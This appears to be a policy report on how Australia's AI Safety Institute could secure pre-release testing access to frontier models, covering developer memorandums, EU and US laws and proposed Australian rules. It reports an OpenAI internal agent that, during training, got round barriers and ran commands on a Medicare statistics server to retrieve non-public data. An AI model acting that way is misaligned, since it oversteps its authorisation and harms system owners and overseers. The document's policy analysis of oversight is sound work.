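These reasons justify only a time-limited head start, because making British testers wait until after a model's launch doesn't make American networks any safer. Much of the software at risk is also the same in both countries, so British testers may find flaws that American agencies need to repair.

One argument for letting allied governments test models is that they are good at it. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the first Mythos model for safety testing in April, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. UK AISI is also much better funded than the American centre, so Washington gave up help that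 would have been hard to replace when it excluded the institute.

A second team is also useful because it makes different mistakes. The two institutes' tests of o1 in 2024 gave quite different impressions of its hacking ability. If two teams each had a 50% chance of missing a flaw, and their methods were independent, both would miss it only 25% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, since teams share methods and their staff talk to one another. But Britain can provide this second opinion just as well by testing after the Americans, as long as it tests before the model's release.

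A reasonable arrangement would therefore give American testers a fixed lead, perhaps ten of the 30 days, and then let allied institutes start early enough for the developer to act on their findings. Developers would dislike any extra delay, but they could avoid most of it by doing their own final checks while the allied institutes test.

Britain could not secure this by itself. It had memorandums with both companies and an institute that Bloomberg described as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but it still lost its priority for access. Dacombe (2026) wrote in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* that the country's access had come to depend on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspected, of the US government. A paper publicised by the University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying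 on commercial contracts. This is sound advice, because only the US government can promise not to interfere. A later administration could still break such a promise, but it would have to do so openly, whereas the September request became public only because somebody told Politico.

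## Whether Australia can get agreements with other developers

Britain had a large institute and memorandums with three developers when the White House interrupted its access in September 2026. Australia has published memorandums with two AI companies, Anthropic and Microsoft, and neither gives it access to an unreleased model. The table shows what was publicly known in December 2026. The last column is a judgement based on what each company has granted elsewhere and what it wants from Australia.

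| Developer | Known arrangement with Australia | Most that another government is known to have | Prospect of testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Memorandum; use of Mythos Preview for cyber defence | Early models and details of safeguards (US, UK) | Good |
| OpenAI | No federal memorandum; a state one on skills and investment | Early models and details of safeguards (US, UK) | Good, for now |
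| Microsoft | Memorandum | Evaluation before release (US) | Fair |
| Google DeepMind | None | "Priority technical access" (UK); evaluation before release (US) | Fair |
| xAI | None | Evaluation before release (US) | Poor |
| Meta | None | None announced | Poor |
| Chinese open-weight developers | None, and none needed after release | None announced | Very poor |

### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic's memorandum offers the Australian AISI only "technical exchanges and collaborations", but officials thought it could lead to more. *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), a Department of Industry, Science and Resources brief for the day of the signing, told ministers that the memorandum would work like a "head agreement". Departments and Anthropic might then negotiate more detailed arrangements, for instance on AI safety. Australia could therefore ask Anthropic to add testing access to the memorandum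 it has already signed. The government has not announced any such addition.

Officials listed their aims for the meeting as encouraging Anthropic's investment, marking the signing and stressing the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. They did not list testing. Anthropic wanted to discuss investment, and officials noted that cheap renewable energy drew it to Australia. A separate agenda for an hour-long technical discussion set aside 15 minutes for how Anthropic tests and monitors its models, and another 15 for its work with governments, including how it would report a crisis affecting public safety. That is enough time for a briefing, which is a sensible first step.

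In June 2026 Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its programme for giving its advanced model Mythos Preview to selected defenders, to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries. They included the Australian government and some Australian companies, according to Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), a federal MP's summary of a news report. This access is for operational use, whereas UK AISI had received the same model for safety testing. The office of Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, declined to give details, so it is unclear whether the Australian AISI can use the model too.

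Microsoft's commitments on safety are more specific. Under the *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), signed on 23 April, the company "will engage" in technical exchanges and joint research with the Australian AISI, including on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities. It also intends to work with the institute to study over-reliance on AI systems and emotional dependence on companion chatbots. Officials had expected little trouble over the safety commitments. An email of 15 April, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026), described Microsoft as "forward leaning" on AI safety language.

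Like Anthropic, Microsoft made the arrangement sound more ambitious in public than it is in the memorandum. It said it would work with the institute to "monitor, test, and evaluate advanced AI systems", according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft commits A$25 billion to expand AI and cloud in Australia*. The memorandum has no clause on testing before release and, like Anthropic's, has no legal effect.

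Another weakness is that the head of Microsoft's business in Australia and New Zealand signed the memorandum. It says that Microsoft "may work with" its American parent, Microsoft Corporation, where appropriate, whereas Britain's agreement with Google DeepMind names the parent company as a party. Microsoft also supplies OpenAI's models through its cloud service, but nothing in the memorandum lets Australia test them.

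Microsoft announced the memorandum alongside a plan to spend A$25 billion in Australia, so it has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government. Microsoft also has a memorandum with the Department of Home Affairs on secure cloud services, cyber security and critical infrastructure, but that memorandum would not give the Australian AISI a model to test.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has no publicly known memorandum with the federal government. South Australia signed one with the company in August 2026, but it covers skills and investment, and the state does not run the national institute.

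Australia matters to OpenAI commercially. In August 2025 the company told the industry department in confidence that it was about to announce an Australian office. It named India and Brazil as the other two priority countries in that round of international investment, according to emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026).

Since September 2026 OpenAI has also had to repair its reputation in Australia. After admitting that its models had entered government websites there without authorisation, it promised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) to help develop ways for companies and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that the company offered credits for cyber defence from a $1 billion fund and a taskforce of outside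 local experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year. The taskforce may produce useful rules and the credits will help defenders, but neither gives the Australian AISI a model to examine.

Australia could reasonably have asked for an access agreement. OpenAI already runs early testing with the American and British institutes, so adding a third would be easier for it than most forms of compensation. It also has a much stronger motive to agree than Altman had in 2023, when OpenAI had nothing to apologise for. But the models responsible were internal, so testing finished products shortly before launch would not have caught the problem. Australia would need access to the models OpenAI uses internally, or at least prompt notice when one misbehaves.

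Poland offers a recent precedent for a safety agreement with a mid-sized country that has no frontier developer. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement with NASK, a Polish national research institute, to "explore collaboration" on safety, security and technical research. This is a weak commitment, but Australia's federal government does not have even that from OpenAI.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

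None of these three companies has a publicly known arrangement with the Australian AISI. The institute says on its website that it works under memorandums with "frontier AI labs" (Australia's AI Safety Institute's *About us*). That could mean just Anthropic and Microsoft, whose texts are public, though an unpublished agreement could also exist.

Google DeepMind is the most promising of the three. It has given Britain the clearest written commitment to access, and Australia could ask for the same clause. Google also wants something from the Australian government. It had flagged a A$20 billion data centre commitment but reportedly paused its plans over tax, according to Business News Australia's *Microsoft pledges a $25b investment on Australian data centre and AI buildout*. However, the Treasury, not the institute, is responsible for tax, and its officials are unlikely to change a tax rule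 in exchange for early access to a model.

xAI has agreed to American evaluation before release, but there is little public evidence of what the company wants from Australia. It might extend its American procedure to an ally at small cost, but it has no obvious reason to do so unprompted.

Neither the American nor the British government appears to have announced a testing agreement with Meta. The company has allowed some outside scrutiny, giving METR the reasoning text of its most capable internal model in early 2026. But it has quarrelled with Australian governments for years over payments for news and over children's use of social media, which may make a voluntary agreement harder to reach.

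### Chinese open-weight models

Once a developer such as Z.ai or DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, the Australian AISI can download them and start work the same day. It can remove the model's safeguards, train it further and study its internal activity, without the developer seeing the questions it asks the model. This is deeper access than any Western developer has promised a government in a published memorandum.

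To run the model, the institute would still have to rent or buy a server with several expensive chips, because a model with 700 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 700 gigabytes. A small institute can afford this. Staff could also practise white-box methods on the model before asking an American company to let them use those methods on a closed one.

The drawback is that testers can download the weights only once everybody else can. If they find that the model gives real help with a biological weapon, they can warn people and advise agencies not to use the model, but it is too late to delay the release.

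Australia would need the developer's consent for an early look, as it does with a closed model. No Chinese developer is known to have offered Australia one, and Australia's membership of Five Eyes would make such an offer awkward for both sides. Testing Chinese models also cannot replace testing American ones, because the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones and so are a poor guide to what the newest closed models can do.

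### Could the Australian institute use the access?

*Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant 2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre, puts the Australian AISI's budget at A$7.5 million a year. The British institute has £66 million (about A$132 million), nearly 18 times as much. Canada's has about A$11 million. The American centre also has little money, but it can draw on staff and laboratories across the federal government.

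If a specialist costs A$250,000 a year including overheads, the institute's annual budget of A$7.5 million would pay for 30 people and leave nothing for computing. A test with 30,000 long agent runs at $50 each would use a fifth of that budget, or more if the price were in US dollars. The institute also has to fund its advisory and international work from the same budget.

The government has hired well for an institute this size. Charlton said in July that the team included former staff of UK AISI and Google DeepMind, and that Professor Paul Salmon would lead its research on safety science. In September Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary of the industry department, told a parliamentary inquiry that the institute had hired Australians back from Silicon Valley. The government does not appear to have published a head count.

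A lack of equipment may have held the institute back more than a lack of skilled staff. In a submission on setting up the institute, officials told ministers that parts of its monitoring and international work were in place, but that its remaining functions depended on recruitment and buying computer systems (Department of Industry, Science and Resources). On 25 May 2026 the department still described the institute as "currently being established".

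With these resources, the institute could probably examine one model at a time for one or two risks. That would be worth doing, but early access to every model from six developers would be of little use. Australia should ask for fewer models and enough time to test them.

### What Australia says it is already testing

Charlton's July statement that the institute was "already testing frontier AI models with technical partners" could describe at least four things. The institute might have tested released models through ordinary paid accounts or by downloading open-weight ones. It might have joined an exercise run by the international network. It might have worked with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), one of its named technical partners, which had access to Mythos Preview by then. Or a developer might have supplied an unreleased model under unpublished terms.

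Charlton did not say which, and nothing else on the public record shows which models the institute tested, when it tested them, or whose access it used. Testing after release seems most likely, because a minister giving a speech about how quickly the institute had started would have had good reason to mention early access if the institute had it.

Evidence from ASD two months later also suggests that the institute lacks regular early access to new models. ASD's director-general, Abigail Bradshaw, told the inquiry that the agency had "the most advanced frontier models available", but that it was learning about abnormal behaviour by AI agents "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". She suggested that Australia might force companies to provide new models early for testing. Information Age reported the hearing in *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in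 Australia* (2026). ASD is the institute's main security partner, and it would probably not have needed to suggest this if the institute already had regular early access. This is an inference, and Bradshaw was speaking for ASD alone. The government could settle the question by publishing the name of one model and the date testing began.

### Separate agreements or shared testing

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes its memorandums as "high-level, non-legally-binding arrangements" and says the government is open to signing similar ones with other leading companies. A separate agreement with each developer would let the institute choose its own questions, such as whether a model gives sound advice about Australian medicines or welfare rules, which British testers are unlikely to check.

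But each agreement also comes with its own legal work, security requirements and launch dates. An institute of perhaps 30 people could not have properly tested all three models that OpenAI and Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, even with unlimited access. Bradshaw described the two companies as "several leagues ahead" of their competitors, so agreements with them would cover the models that Australia's cyber agency depends on most, and further agreements would add much less.

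Shared testing would be cheaper. Under their May 2026 memorandum, Australia and Britain aim to share information about emerging capabilities and good testing practice, and to do joint research, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The overview does not mention access to models, and UK AISI would presumably need a developer's permission before showing Australians an unreleased model.

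A developer could give that permission once, by adding partner institutes to its British agreement. Australian staff could then join a British test team and work in its secure environment, where they would learn quickly. The Australian AISI could offer something in return, such as cyber tests it designs with ASD.

Under this approach, Australia would lose access whenever Britain did. The White House's request in September would also have shut out Australian testers working through London. Even one separate agreement would give Australia some protection if a developer had a dispute with Britain, but none if Washington asked the developer to withhold models from all foreign governments.

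The international network has ten member governments, so it depends less on any one country's decisions. Its joint exercises improve measurement methods that the Australian AISI can use on any model. But the exercises are not designed to give a developer the answer it needs about its own product a week before launch.

### Merchant's case for a narrow focus

Merchant recommends that the institute limit itself mainly to national security tests. Merchant argues that Australia depends on the United States for frontier AI and cannot escape this by building its own models, so it should instead negotiate good terms with the US government, the leading developers and the companies that run data centres. To do so, Australia needs things that Americans value, cannot easily engineer around and cannot readily get elsewhere.

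Ordinary model testing no longer meets that description. The network's ten governments and a growing private industry all do it, and British assurance firms alone had revenue of about £1 billion in 2024. Tests that use classified knowledge of weapons and cyber attacks are scarcer, because they require staff and systems that American agencies trust. Australia has these through Five Eyes. It is also spending A$9.9 billion over ten years on REDSPICE, an expansion of ASD's cyber capabilities, and Merchant argues that attacking and defending networks takes much the same skills as testing whether a model can do so. Some REDSPICE staff work below the top-secret level, which would make it easier for the institute to collaborate with them.

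Merchant wants Australia to convene the Five Eyes institutes for joint tests of open-weight models from rival countries, combining the technical results with intelligence about how adversaries might use those models. Australia's knowledge of China and its position in the Indo-Pacific would help. The opportunity may not last, because the United States could do the work itself or another ally could volunteer first.

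This is persuasive as a way for a small institute to specialise, but less convincing as a way to get early access to American models. Merchant uses "access" to mean being able to use the most capable models on the same terms as Americans, with reliable computing in Australia for sensitive work. The report rates Britain's memorandums above Australia's on grounds of supply, because Britain's commit developers to deploying AI in government. Merchant does propose that agreements with developers include joint national security evaluation, but mainly as something Australia would offer in return for supply.

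Joint tests of Chinese open-weight models would also need no agreement with a developer. They might earn Australia goodwill in Washington, which it could use to ask for early access to American models. But goodwill seems to have limits. Soon after the report was published on 20 August 2026, the White House asked American companies to make Britain wait for access, even though Britain belongs to Five Eyes and has a much larger institute than Australia's.

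### Why the government prefers a broad mandate

In his speech, Charlton explained why the government wants an institute that does more. Australia has decided to regulate AI through existing bodies, including those for medicines, consumer protection, workplace safety and online safety. These regulators cannot all hire people who understand frontier models, so they need a shared source of expertise. Charlton argued that everyday harms, such as a faulty medical device or an automated decision nobody can explain, deserve attention alongside the newer risks of advanced systems.

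With a narrow mandate, Australia could also lose some of what it has already won. Microsoft's most specific promise to the institute is to study emotional dependence on chatbots, which has little to do with national security. The institute's research with the Gradient Institute on interacting agents would only partly fit the mandate. Merchant responds that the new Office of AI in the prime minister's department can handle coordination, but coordinating regulators is a different task from explaining to one of them how a model works.

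The institute's broad role is harder to defend on a budget of A$7.5 million, because little will remain for testing if that money has to cover advice to every regulator, monitoring of harms across the economy, diplomacy and original research. A reasonable compromise would keep the broad advisory role but limit the institute's own intensive tests to cyber security, where ASD can supply people and secure systems. For biology and chemistry, the institute could rely on British and American results and focus on checking whether they apply in Australia.

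### What Australia can offer

Developers already have access to Australia's attractive market. Anthropic sells to Canva and the Commonwealth Bank without having to show the government anything before release. Both published memorandums rule out any advantage in government purchasing. The government could refuse to buy a model until the Australian AISI had tested it. This would give the institute useful information about products that agencies are about to use, but the developer could still sell the model to everyone else in the meantime.

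Data centre sites are worth more to the companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) notes that Australia's land and renewable energy attract AI companies, despite a local backlash. But Australia competes with countries such as India and Japan. Merchant counts disclosed commitments by the big American cloud companies of about US$36.2 billion in India, US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$16.5 billion in Australia.

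The government published expectations for data centre developers in March 2026, covering the national interest, clean energy, water, jobs and local research. It could add cooperation with the institute, but the company that builds a data centre is often not the one that trains the model. A planning condition on Amazon would not oblige Anthropic to hand anything over. Merchant wants such conditions to secure supply by guaranteeing computing capacity, continuity and prices.

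Minerals affect testing even less directly. Merchant projects that Australia could supply 32 per cent of the processed gallium produced outside China by the end of the decade, or 55 per cent with a second plant. Gallium goes into computer chips, so the US government cares about it, but an AI developer does not negotiate over gallium. Australia could use its minerals to get a promise from Washington in the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the two countries are still negotiating. Merchant's proposed exemption from export controls on AI models would protect Australian users from another ban like June's, but it would not prevent an informal request like September's. To prevent one, Australia would need the deal to say that its institute may test American models before release. Merchant's proposal to name national security evaluation as a priority in the deal comes close to this.

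Intelligence ties bear most directly on safety testing, because ASD knows how foreign states attack Australian networks and developers cannot buy that knowledge. A test based on that knowledge could show whether a new model would help those attackers, which gives a company a better reason to cooperate than an investment announcement does. The test would also appeal to the US government if Australian testers could run it before the model's launch.

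Bradshaw and other officials see another opportunity in persuading companies to train frontier models in Australia. They argue that this would give the government "access and influence", and it would put at least some unreleased models on Australian soil. The main obstacle is copyright law, which Jenna Priestley of the Attorney-General's Department told the inquiry was the "key concern" of frontier AI companies. They cannot currently train models in Australia on Australian content. The government is considering a change, but many writers and artists oppose it, and the rights it would be trading for early access belong to them.

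Even then, a company would have to move important training work to Australia before the government gained much influence over it, which would take years. Legislation might work faster, and the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). A developer that expects a legal duty to cooperate has a reason to negotiate voluntary terms while it can still influence them.

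## Access required by law

A developer that refuses a test under a voluntary agreement faces no penalty. A statute can penalize refusal, and it also binds companies that have not signed an agreement. The European Union has been able to enforce such a law since August 2026. Australia's government announced plans for one in November, after an OpenAI model broke into a government website while OpenAI was still training and testing the model.

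### What a statute adds and what it costs

A legal duty to give evaluators access takes away a developer's choice about whether to be tested. If British law had required a test of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic would have had to weigh the White House's request against a fine.

Governments also need the power to demand information, because they cannot ask to test a model they don't know about. They could use it to get a list of models in training, records of past incidents and the company's own test results. Any penalty has to be large to matter to a company with billions in revenue.

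The power to delay or block a release is the most contentious. Without it, a developer can go ahead with a launch even after testers find a serious danger. But officials may use the power too readily, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed and rarely notice the benefits of a product they delayed. A legislature can require access without granting this power, and rely on publicity and existing law when a test finds a problem.

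Compulsion could also make exchanges between testers and developers slower and more guarded. If what an engineer tells a tester can be used as evidence to fine the company, its lawyers will want to approve every answer. Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 deals with a similar problem by limiting how officials can use what companies tell the National Cyber Security Coordinator about an incident. An AI law could protect candid answers in the same way and still penalise a company that lied or refused.

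A developer might instead keep its models out of a small market. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models from the European Union because the rules there were too unpredictable. The EU has about 450 million people and Australia about 28 million, so a company would lose much less by leaving Australia. In 2021 Facebook removed news from its Australian service for about a week during a dispute over payments to publishers, and restored it after the government agreed to amend the law. AI developers could try the same tactic. They would have less reason to do so if Australia asked for roughly what they already give Britain and the United States, because the extra work would be small.

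### The European Union's powers

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer under Article 91. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing before requesting access.

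The formal request states the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The Commission can ask for access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That covers black-box tests and probably much more, but Article 92 does not mention weights or models with their safeguards turned off, so a company could contest a request for either. The Commission can appoint outside experts with skills it lacks to do the work.

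If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers' duties under these rules began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use Article 92 or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

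The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92. The EU's cyber security agency began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026, but it did so after months of talks and without any known legal demand. The Commission had gained its enforcement powers a month earlier. This may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, but there is no public evidence that the powers influenced its decision.

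Article 92 does not create a routine test before release either, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations, whereas some outside testers have had a week or less.

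OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign still has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Under the code, the developer chooses the evaluators and reports the results to the AI Office, so European officials will usually read reports of tests rather than run them.

### American and British proposals

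The United States has no federal law that requires AI developers to submit to testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed one in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of advanced models to take part in tests run by the Department of Energy and hand over material on request, including weights. A company that released a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Because the penalty is for refusing to take part, a developer that cooperated could still release a model that did badly in the tests.

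In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

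Without licensing, a developer can pick an evaluator that is inexperienced or eager for repeat business. But licensing lets the government decide who may examine AI companies, and it could exclude an evaluator whose findings it disliked. The White House's treatment of CAISI in 2026 is a reason to take that risk seriously.

The court requirement is harder to defend as drafted. A test can show that a model would help somebody build a weapon, but not that anyone is about to build one, which the word "imminent" seems to require. Some review by a judge would still be valuable. For example, a court could have demanded the details that the Commerce Department left out of its June letter about Fable 5. A judge who could read classified evidence within days and applied a standard such as a substantial likelihood of serious harm would protect companies from arbitrary orders without making justified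 ones nearly impossible to obtain.

Britain's institute still has no legal right to access models. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten things missing from British regulation, including statutory powers for model access, controls on training and internal deployment, mandatory incident reporting, and a power to stop a model.

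### The Medicare portal breach

An incident on 19 June 2026 led to Australia's proposals. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Between about 4 and 5 am eastern Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance.

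The agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back. It also retrieved non-public statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or anyone's personal information.

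OpenAI said the access happened "during internal training and evaluation". The model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards on the company's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had been told no and had found a way around some of the barriers. Pearlman's *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) reported that Albanese did not consider the breach malicious.

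OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". In early September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Altman in California to discuss working together on advanced models. Altman may not have known about the breach when they met. The government says it first received notice of the breach in an email on 10 September.

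The email arrived at 2.42 am in Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and did not see the message until the following afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. According to Information Age, the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AISI learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. Albanese made it public at the United Nations on 23 September.

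OpenAI took 83 days to tell the government about the breach, about 54 before the company documented it and 29 afterwards. A law that required notice within five days of discovery would therefore have shortened the delay by 24 days, less than a third. To avoid the rest, OpenAI would have had to notice sooner what its agent was doing.

The company apologised on 28 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that new monitoring let staff stop training if a model used the internet in a way it should not. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents (Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026)). Asked whether one of OpenAI's models could break into a water or gas facility, Kwon said the company didn't know, because it would depend on the facility's security. That uncertainty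 is a good reason to control what a model can reach during training.

The breach did little damage but was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). It is not clear that the breach broke any Australian law, because computer crimes usually require a person to intend the unauthorised access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI told the agent to break in.

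### What Australia has proposed and what is law

Australia had already begun to move away from voluntary rules. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, still recommended against mandatory safeguards, according to *Australian AI Update* by the law firm White & Case. In July 2026 Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of Australian Standards for AI (*AI in Australia's interests*). The Office of AI would draft them, with legislation due in parliament in early 2027 (Information Age, *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*).

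The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) made the first detailed proposals in *Getting it right* (2026), a September consultation paper on AI training and large data centres. According to Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, the proposals included safety conditions for training frontier models, including incident reporting.

After the breach, the parliamentary inquiry sent Albanese early advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The second proposal would give the state its own access, but only to models trained there. It would not have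 covered the model that broke into the Medicare portal unless OpenAI had been training it in Australia, which is very unlikely.

The government's investigation, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found that the "initial timeliness and method of disclosure were inadequate". It also criticised the government, whose procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for an incident like this one. Its recommendations on AI companies are mild. It recommends that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of safety incidents, explore staff exchanges with developers, and keep encouraging them to do research, training and safety work in Australia.

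Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. Accepting a recommendation to consider a measure does not commit the government to adopting it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the review created no new duty and set no start date.

Albanese's announcement the same day went much further. Frontier AI companies operating in Australia will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). They will also have to identify and manage serious risks and publish their safety plans. A new regulator will enforce these duties. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that reportable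 incidents would include "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions, and that the government had not yet said how large the fines would be.

None of this is law, and in December 2026 a company could still refuse to let Australians test a model, or take three months to report a breach, without violating any of the promised standards. The nearest new legal duty, which is unrelated to testing, starts on 10 December. Neely explains that organisations covered by the Privacy Act must then disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people.

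It is also unsettled whether the government itself will get access. A company could "allow independent evaluation" by hiring a private auditor and sending the government a summary. Marles said that new models should be tested independently and, according to Stanciuc, that the AI Safety Institute would do this in Australia. This is the clearest indication so far that a public body would examine the models, but it was a remark at a press conference. The bill would have to name the institute and specify the depth and timing of its access. Parliament would also have to fund the work, because the institute could not test every developer's models on its present budget.

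The government does not appear to have proposed a power to delay or block a release. The table compares the Australian plan with other countries' laws and bills.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who would evaluate | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints | The Commission |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Senate bill from September 2025 | Department of Energy | Developers that refuse to take part may not release |
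| Anthropic's draft bill (US) | Under revision | Evaluators without a licence | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Australian Standards for AI | Announced; bill due in early 2027 | Independent evaluators, probably including the Australian AISI | Not announced |

### Access before a model is finished

OpenAI was still training and evaluating the model when it caused the Medicare breach, so testing shortly before release would have come too late to prevent it. Altman's 2023 promise covered upcoming releases, so even if OpenAI had kept it, Australian researchers might never have seen this internal model.

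An access law therefore needs an earlier trigger. Requiring access from a model's first use outside its development team would cover most internal use, but would still have come too late for the Medicare portal, because the agent was part of the development process.

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the computing used to train a model reaches 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or after the developer learns that it will. This threshold is practical because companies plan large training runs well in advance and record the computing they use. But computing is a better measure of a model's size than of its danger, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computing. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission might therefore learn about a model during training but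 have no clear right to evaluate it until it goes on the market.

For incidents like the one in June, a better trigger would be a developer first connecting a model in training to the live internet. Companies start too many training runs for anyone to approve each one, but many runs share the same environment. Evaluators could check that environment once, by trying to get out of it and seeing whether the alarms go off, and check it again when the company changes it substantially. They would not need the weights or the newest model. The Australian Signals Directorate already has people who can test networks, so Australia could contribute to this work more easily than to an evaluation of biological risk.

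Inspectors could also come on fixed dates, say every three months, and examine the company's most capable model at the time. METR's review of four developers' internal models in early 2026 was close to this. Regular visits are easier for evaluators to staff, and a company cannot avoid them by postponing a launch. The weakness is that models improve between visits, and at the rate METR measured, the length of task they can complete grows by almost 80 per cent in three months.

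Evaluators who work inside the company would leave fewer gaps, but they could not watch everything. Suppose a developer has two billion runs to review and its software flags one in a million as suspicious. If each person can check 20 records a day, a team of six would need more than three weeks to read the 2,000 flagged records. The developer's own systems have to do most of the monitoring, and outsiders can be most useful by testing whether those systems catch a planted example of bad behaviour.

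A foreign government would find all of this harder than requiring a report. Australian inspectors cannot enter an office in San Francisco without the company's consent, though a law could make consent a condition of selling to Australian customers. The EU's code of practice gives companies five days to notify the AI Office of a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Australia could adopt similar limits and name a contact point staffed around the clock.

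The November announcement already applies security controls to "all stages" of development, so it covers earlier stages than most access agreements do. It does not specify when the independent evaluation must happen. If the bill requires evaluation only before release, the requirement would not cover an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal.
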